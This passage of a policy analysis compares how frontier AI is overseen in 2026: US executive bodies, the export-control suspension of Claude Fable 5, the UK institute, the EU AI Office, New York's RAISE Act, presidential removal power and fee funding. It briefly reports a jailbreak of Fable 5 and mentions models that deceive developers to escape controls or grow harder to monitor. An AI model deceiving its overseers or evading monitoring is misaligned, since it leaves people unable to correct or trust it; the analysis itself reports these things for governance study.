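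A regulator might have needed a year or more to write such a duty into a rule. But the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't fine a company that reports late. Only an agency with its own legal powers could penalize the company, and only if the company had also broken a law that the agency enforces.

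The Justice Department has since created a task force that might supply some of this legal authority. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department published on 5 November, puts the task force in charge of coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and makes it the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI-related investigation or bring charges. According to an article in the National Law Review, this is likely to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

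At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules there. On 3 December its members met the six companies that signed the White House accord. Besides the deadlines for auditors and internal teams, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The two sides also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate, widespread threat.

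The Force answers to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Both can question its members and the president can disband it, so they are a forum in Bovens's sense. But they meet in private, and they also want the American AI industry to stay ahead.

### The June 2026 order on voluntary access

The administration had already designed a system for testing models before release. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to prepare it. They had to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic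 intelligence, decides which models reach that level.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework, which was due by 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
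- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before its public release. Even so, 30 days is little time, since adversarial testing alone could take two months.

The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although pre-release testing had been the center's main work. It gives the director of NIST, the center's parent agency, only a consulting role on behalf of the commerce secretary. The president could therefore give an intelligence agency the main decision about dangerous models without abolishing the center or asking Congress.

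Secrecy makes the tester harder to question, though it may be sensible when a test shows how to break into a power station. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that officials will share results with developers only "as appropriate", and that the order sets no deadlines for their replies. Developers have little chance to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

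Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. A developer could reasonably have read this as a promise that the government wouldn't block models, but another clause preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency could still block a model if a different law allowed it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such a power to direct Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model. Fable was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos went to a more limited group with some of those safeguards removed. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American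 export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, including foreigners inside the United States, so the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect at once. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

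According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

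InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had brought the jailbreak to the White House. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote publicly that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the safety issue so that Fable could return "as soon as possible". But the evidence for the suspension stayed private, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the problem small.

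The government partly relented after two weeks. On 27 June Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to some organisations, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. The reversal came through weeks of private talks, without a court ruling.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with extra restrictions intended to meet the government's concerns. According to the website gmagazine, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The same site says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them very strong. The filter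 also blocks harmless programming work more often than before.

If that account is right, the government cut off every customer's access to two models over a problem that a filter could largely solve. Export controls let it act within hours. But they regulate who receives a technology, and the complaint was about what the technology could do. A legal power designed for AI might have let officials restrict certain cyber tasks while other uses continued.

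Export law also gives companies few ways to object. The main statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and from most ordinary court review. If the directive rested on that statute, Anthropic's best hope of getting its models back was to negotiate, whatever it thought of the evidence.

The reasons for the suspension never became public, and no independent body reviewed them afterwards. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop models, but wanted it to be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have benefited Anthropic in June, but it would also benefit the next developer to receive a letter like this.

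### Britain's access to American models

The British institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and this became a problem in September. Anthropic had let American testers, but not the institute, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of the House of Commons business committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Parliament could ask the institute to explain what had happened, but neither could make Anthropic hand over the model.

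The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model", since the developers were American. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

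Yet de Zoete also wrote in the letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements can be true if American officials finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before then. In that case, the Americans would have controlled how much time the institute had, even for models it did test.

The request also ended informally. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers to reach technology executives. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test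 latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit calls Britain's agency the best-funded government body of its kind. The agency's funding paid for skilled testers, but an office in Washington could still keep new models from them with a request.

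### What speed bought and what it cost

Measured by the five clocks, these bodies were quickest at whatever a leader could order alone.

| Clock | UK AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Super Intelligence Force | Commerce Department's Fable directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the body | Seven months from taskforce to institute | Announcement two days after Biden's order | Five days after the accord | No new body |
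| Hiring | Just over 30 London staff after 13 months | First-year budget of up to $10 million | Serving officials lead it | No new staff |
| Changing a rule | New focus by announcement; no power to bind developers | New mission by announcement; no power to bind developers | Demand for incident reports within five days, with no penalties of its own | New restriction in one letter |
| Completing a test | First published results six months after the summit | First pre-release results within three months of the agreements | No testers | No published test results |
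| Ordering an emergency stop | No power | No power | No power | Same day; 18 days to lift |

Only the Commerce Department could order a stop, and it could because Congress had given it export powers for other purposes. The table also suggests a sixth clock, the time it takes to undo a mistake. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, more than a third of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. That is faster than most lawsuits, but expensive for a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

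One argument for informal institutes is trust between engineers. A developer may be more willing to show a flaw to testers who can't fine it. Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. De Zoete described daily contact with companies including Anthropic. An institute can also redesign its tests whenever models change, without writing a formal rule, and companies have little reason to sue over a test they agreed to.

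These advantages are real, and OpenAI's one-day repair is a good example. But the evidence comes from companies that chose to cooperate, and only on models they were willing to share. A developer with something to hide is most likely to refuse, and an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass them. The British institute chose not to name the five models in its first results, which is consistent with that worry, though it may have had other reasons.

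Critics of informal oversight can point to sudden changes. Britain and the United States each gave their institutes new names and priorities within five months of each other in 2025. US federal policy on developers went from required tests and reports to voluntary access, and ten days later to an export ban on two models. In each case, a company or foreign government could have made plans based on the earlier policy and found them outdated within days.

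Legislation would have helped with some of these problems more than others. Congress could have written the American center's tasks into law and required the Commerce Department to give reasons for stopping a model. Britain has a harder problem, because the companies whose models it most wants to test are American. It could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if Washington told a developer to withhold the model, the developer would have to defy one of the two governments or stay out of the British market.

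## What does a regulator created by law add?

When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no obvious tribunal to appeal to. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties asked what legal basis the order had, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. When the department withdrew the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". A law written for frontier AI could settle in advance what officials may order, what evidence they need and who can overturn their orders.

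### Powers that need a statute

A statutory regulator can demand access to a model and punish a developer that refuses, whereas a government institute can only request access. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission fine a developer for withholding information or access, even if nobody has shown that its model is unsafe.

A statute can also let an overseer block a model's release or withdraw it afterwards. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot sell a model until the overseer approves it. Under a recall system, the developer can release the model without approval, and the overseer can later order it off the market. A slow overseer delays the developer under licensing and leaves the public exposed to a potentially harmful model under recall.

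A law can give the overseer an income, such as a levy, that a minister can't cut off with an announcement. Creating an overseer by law doesn't guarantee such an income, since Congress votes each year on the budgets of many long-established agencies. A law can also give developers a right of appeal, specifying which court will hear the case and whether the developer has to obey in the meantime.

### Amodei's proposal for an agency like the FAA

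In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI on the model of the FAA, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. An FAA-style law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic instead backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents, so that legislators could learn what to regulate. Amodei thinks that stage ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security.

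Under his proposal, a developer whose model exceeded a set amount of training computation would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester. The tester would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Officials could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model files from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

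Amodei leaves open who would do the testing. It could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic set out the details in a separate document, the Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had commented on the Fable suspension, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Queues are a reasonable worry because a leading model typically stays ahead for only seven weeks, but their length would depend on how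 many testers the agency had and how many models it had to review. The argument about China is harder to test. A delayed release needn't delay research, though it does delay the revenue that pays for research.

Amodei shares some of this concern about other regulators. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and that AI could produce more new drugs than the system can handle. The agency he proposes would therefore have to work far faster than the regulators of older industries.

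### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's certification process would also be too slow for frontier AI. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an old aircraft, in January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. At the recent rate, the leading AI model would change almost 40 times in those five years.

The FAA keeps up even this pace only because manufacturers do much of the work. American law has long let the agency delegate certification tasks to private people. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a system the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The company pays and supervises them. Before that, the FAA itself appointed many of the engineers who did this work, and they reported to it directly.

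By November 2016, the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45.

Two MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, but key FAA officials didn't learn how much MCAS had changed.

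An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not passed on problems they knew about. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

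Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX throughout the four and a half months between the two crashes, but its officials weren't willing to use it. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It issued instructions to pilots and let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe did so a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March, three days after the crash, and then kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months.

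Congress had encouraged more delegation in a law signed on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash. It changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and assign its own staff to advise these employees. Managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties. The FAA can't delegate approval of a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS, and their workers gained whistleblower protection.

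The reform kept delegation but made it safer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing staff who raised concerns could still suffer for it, for instance in their pay. The month before, the cover over an unused door opening had blown out of a MAX in flight. Boeing's error was in manufacturing rather than design, but accident investigators also faulted the FAA's oversight.

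Amodei wants outside testers, so his plan avoids the most obvious weakness of the Boeing arrangement. But that arrangement existed because the manufacturer had more engineers than the regulator and knew the aircraft better, and AI developers have the same advantages. A regulator with too few specialists of its own may end up relying on the developers, whatever its statute requires.

### The EU AI Office

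The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest legal powers over frontier developers so far, but getting them took more than five years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during negotiations. The act became law in August 2024, the duties on model developers began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

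Part of the delay was deliberate, because legislators gave developers a year to adapt between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model developers in Europe, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The EU's AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. The AI Act doesn't require approval before release, so this power works like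 a product recall. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A small staff exercises these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds. The Commission's employment rules make this gap hard to close quickly because they fix pay by grade and normally require EU citizenship, which excludes many specialists working in London and San Francisco.

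The AI Office makes up for some of this with outsiders. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor at Oxford, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal warning, or qualified alert, which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel can't punish anyone, but it can raise an alarm when officials would rather wait.

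The AI Office first used its powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler dates its first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

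In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Britain's institute could have asked the same questions, but it couldn't have fined the companies for misleading answers.

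The AI Office can take stronger measures, and some campaigners want it to. An open letter that Uuk summarises calls on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check figures such as the amount of computing used in training. Checking them would take more specialists than the evaluation unit had in August.

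Politics may also slow enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. That approach, like the office's requests for information, could be sensible for a new regulator with few staff, or it could be a way to avoid a trade dispute.

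### New York's office for frontier AI

New York created its regulator faster but gave it less power. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December and signed a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

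The final law is weaker than the bill of June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and mainly requires disclosure.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) oversees developers under the law. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has long experience of cyber security rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can write further rules as needed, a power California's equivalent law doesn't give its agency. The strictest duties apply to frontier developers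 with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and normally send DIGIT a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Together they pay the office's running costs.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the law defines an incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Events like the break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal might not qualify, although a regulator would surely want to hear about them.

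The attorney general, rather than DIGIT, seeks the main penalties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that her office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. These penalties are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would therefore risk at most about 0.2% of it for a first violation in New York, compared with 3% in Europe. For the largest developers, the New York penalty is negligible, and damage to their reputation may matter more.

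Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September, although staff elsewhere in the department had already begun preparing, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by evaluating advanced systems and reviewing companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. DIGIT's first annual report is due in 2028, so the public must wait at least a year to judge its work.

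| Power | EU AI Office | New York's DIGIT | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Can inspect designs, factories and records |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, sought by the attorney general | Civil penalties for each violation |
| Stopping a product | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release | No power to block a model as unsafe | Certifies aircraft before use and can ground them |
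| Money | EU budget | Payments from large developers | Mostly aviation taxes, which Congress releases each year |
| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | The state's courts | An independent safety board or the federal courts, depending on the order |

### Congress and Parliament

Congress could still override New York's law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, compared with up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

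A Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress in September, with President Trump opposed to regulation.

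The November elections changed who controls Congress but haven't yet produced a law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By 1 December the party hadn't agreed whether a special committee should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that deals with data centres and their energy costs. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain, since President Trump can veto a bill.

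Britain is further from a statute. Peter Kyle promised a law in November 2024, but there was still none when Parliament's human rights committee considered the subject in 2026.

### Who could fire the regulator

President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, takes this as a warning about what would happen to a federal regulator. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that three plans would each end with an official whom the president could fire at will: Senator Bernie Sanders's for a new cabinet agency, Senate Majority Leader John Thune's for an office that could block releases, and the Treasury's for an AI version of FINRA.

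For most of a century, Congress could prevent this. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in 1933 because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect members of such a commission from removal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later created many agencies on that assumption.

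In March 2025 President Trump fired another FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026) reports that he gave none of the reasons in the statute and told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A lower court ruled the firing unlawful under the 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the president six to three and overruled that decision. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the Court held that the Constitution forbids limiting the president's reasons for firing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

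The Federal Reserve kept its protection. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor* (2026) reports that on the same day the Court refused to let the president remove Fed governor Lisa Cook. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the Federal Reserve and the courts rather than ordinary agencies. Congress might be able to protect an agency head from dismissal if the agency only tests models and publishes the results. An agency that could fine developers or block models would almost certainly exercise executive power, so giving it more power would leave Congress less able to protect its head.

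The ruling matters less to Amodei's plan than Gadinis suggests. The FAA's administrator has a five-year term, but the law never limited the president's power to end it early. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would have answered to the president even before the June ruling. The ruling does prevent Congress from modeling one on the old FTC, whose commissioners the president could remove only for cause.

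Gadinis would rather have an independent private body write a standard for frontier developers and outside auditors check that they follow it. His precedent is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and the profession ran it for a quarter of a century. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new body replaced the committee. Its full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a board of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

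This history shows that a private standard-setter can become independent of the industry that pays for it, but the club reformed only when a regulator with legal power withheld something the club wanted. The president can now dismiss SEC commissioners too. If an AI standards board needed a federal agency to make developers obey, the White House could still influence the board through that agency.

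Supporters of the ruling think the president should control agencies. According to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, the Court reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must remain accountable to the president. Voters can replace a president. An AI regulator would decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for new medicines, profits or an advantage over China. If no elected person could dismiss its head, voters would have little chance to correct a regulator that was too strict or too lax. Voters do seem to care about AI, since Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

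This is a good argument for letting elected leaders set the level of acceptable risk. It is weaker when the question is whether a particular model helped testers plan an attack. A president who favoured the developer could fire the official who reported that it did, and the public might never learn of the finding. Congress can't prevent the firing, but it can require the agency to publish its findings and reasons, and courts can strike down an order that ignores the evidence.

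Courts are less useful when an agency does nothing. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, they have generally let agencies decide whether to enforce a law in a particular case. Under a recall system, an official could therefore protect a favoured company by taking no action against its model. A licensing system would require the official to sign an approval, which Congress could demand to see and a court might be able to review.

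## How can oversight be paid for without relying on taxes?

A legislature can give an overseer strong powers but too little money to use them. Fees, levies and gifts can make up the shortfall, but whoever sets the amount or can withhold it gains some influence over the overseer. Money that arrives late is also of little use in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

### Why an American agency can't simply accept money

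If OpenAI sent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $50 million to hire testers, officials would have to deposit the money in the Treasury unless a law let the center keep it. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates back to 1849, requires anyone who receives money for the federal government to do this as soon as practicable. Spending it would then require an appropriation, a law in which Congress allows spending for a stated purpose.

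Agencies also can't top up their budgets from other sources without authority from Congress. Government lawyers call doing so augmentation. The reasoning is that when Congress gives an agency $10 million, it is also deciding that the agency shouldn't do $60 million worth of work. The Antideficiency Act also generally bars agencies from accepting volunteer labour except in emergencies, so a developer couldn't just lend the center 20 engineers.

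These rules have exceptions. The Commerce Department has long had legal authority to accept gifts that help its work. NIST, the center's parent agency, can also take money, staff and equipment from companies under joint research agreements. So the $50 million might be lawful, though officials would have to explain why they took it from a company whose models they test.

A federal agency that wants to fund its work through fees needs legal permission both to charge them and to keep the money. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for many services, but the fees go to the Treasury unless another law lets the agency keep them.

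| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who can withhold it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine review fees | Congress sets the formula; the FDA calculates the rates | Congress | With each application, and every October |
| Nuclear licensing fees | Congress sets the budget; the regulator sets rates to recover it | Congress | In bills during the year |
| Audit regulator's levy | The regulator proposes; the SEC approves | The SEC | Each year, after the SEC's approval |
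| Agency foundation | Donors, by agreement with the foundation | Donors, until they pay | After negotiation, often in instalments |
| Direct philanthropy | Donors | Donors | From days to many months |

### Fees for medicines and reactors

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992. Reviews were slow, so the industry accepted fees in return for deadlines and more reviewers. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Companies also pay an annual program fee of $416,857 for each approved medicine that the law covers. The FDA puts the base revenue from both fees at about $1.5 billion, before adjusting for inflation and other factors.

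By law, the FDA aims to raise only a fifth of this money from applications and the rest from program fees. The program fee therefore works much like a levy. An AI overseer could copy this split, with a large annual charge for each developer and a smaller one for each model.

Fee money arrives quickly once the law is in place. In the latest round, FDA published its rates on 30 July 2026, emailed invoices on 18 August and asked for full payment by 1 October, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. But FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* traces both charges to a statute, so the agency can't create a new fee when its work grows.

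Congress also keeps control because it has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA's current authority runs only through September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry, so the companies paying the fees have a say in how it works. Congress must also allow the FDA to collect and spend the fees in each year's appropriation. During the 43-day government shutdown of October and November 2025, the agency couldn't accept fees for the new fiscal year, so it couldn't take new drug applications that required one. An AI regulator with the same rules would have been unable to accept new models for almost as long as a leading model typically stays ahead.

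A 2019 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities. The commission charges for reviews by the hour, at a standard rate of roughly $320. Under a 2024 law, developers of advanced reactors pay less than half of that. The commission also charges more than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor.

But Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, and the fees mostly reimburse the government. An increase in reactor applications doesn't automatically pay for more reviewers. The fees save taxpayers money, but the regulator gains little independence from Congress and can't expand quickly.

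Hourly billing would suit AI tests whose cost is hard to predict, such as a search for hidden deception. But it would leave a small developer unsure of its bill and give the overseer no financial reason to finish early. The FDA's fixed fees avoid both problems, but a company pays no more for a difficult application than for an easy one.

### The audit regulator's levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and the law that created it keeps its income out of the Treasury, so it doesn't need an annual appropriation.

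Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy called the accounting support fee. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts the levy at $306 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and broker-dealers the rest. Companies pay according to their market value. Not paying is a serious problem for a company, because its auditor can't give a clean opinion on its accounts while its share is overdue.

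The PCAOB mainly inspects audit firms, but their clients pay most of its costs. Thousands of companies share the cost, so no single one can do much damage by refusing to pay. An AI overseer could similarly charge large businesses that buy AI services as well as the few developers that sell them. Deciding who counts as a buyer would be difficult because nearly every large company uses AI.

The SEC controls the size of the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB (2025) approved a budget of $362.1 million on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called his agency's oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" and compared the levy to a tax on public companies (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026).

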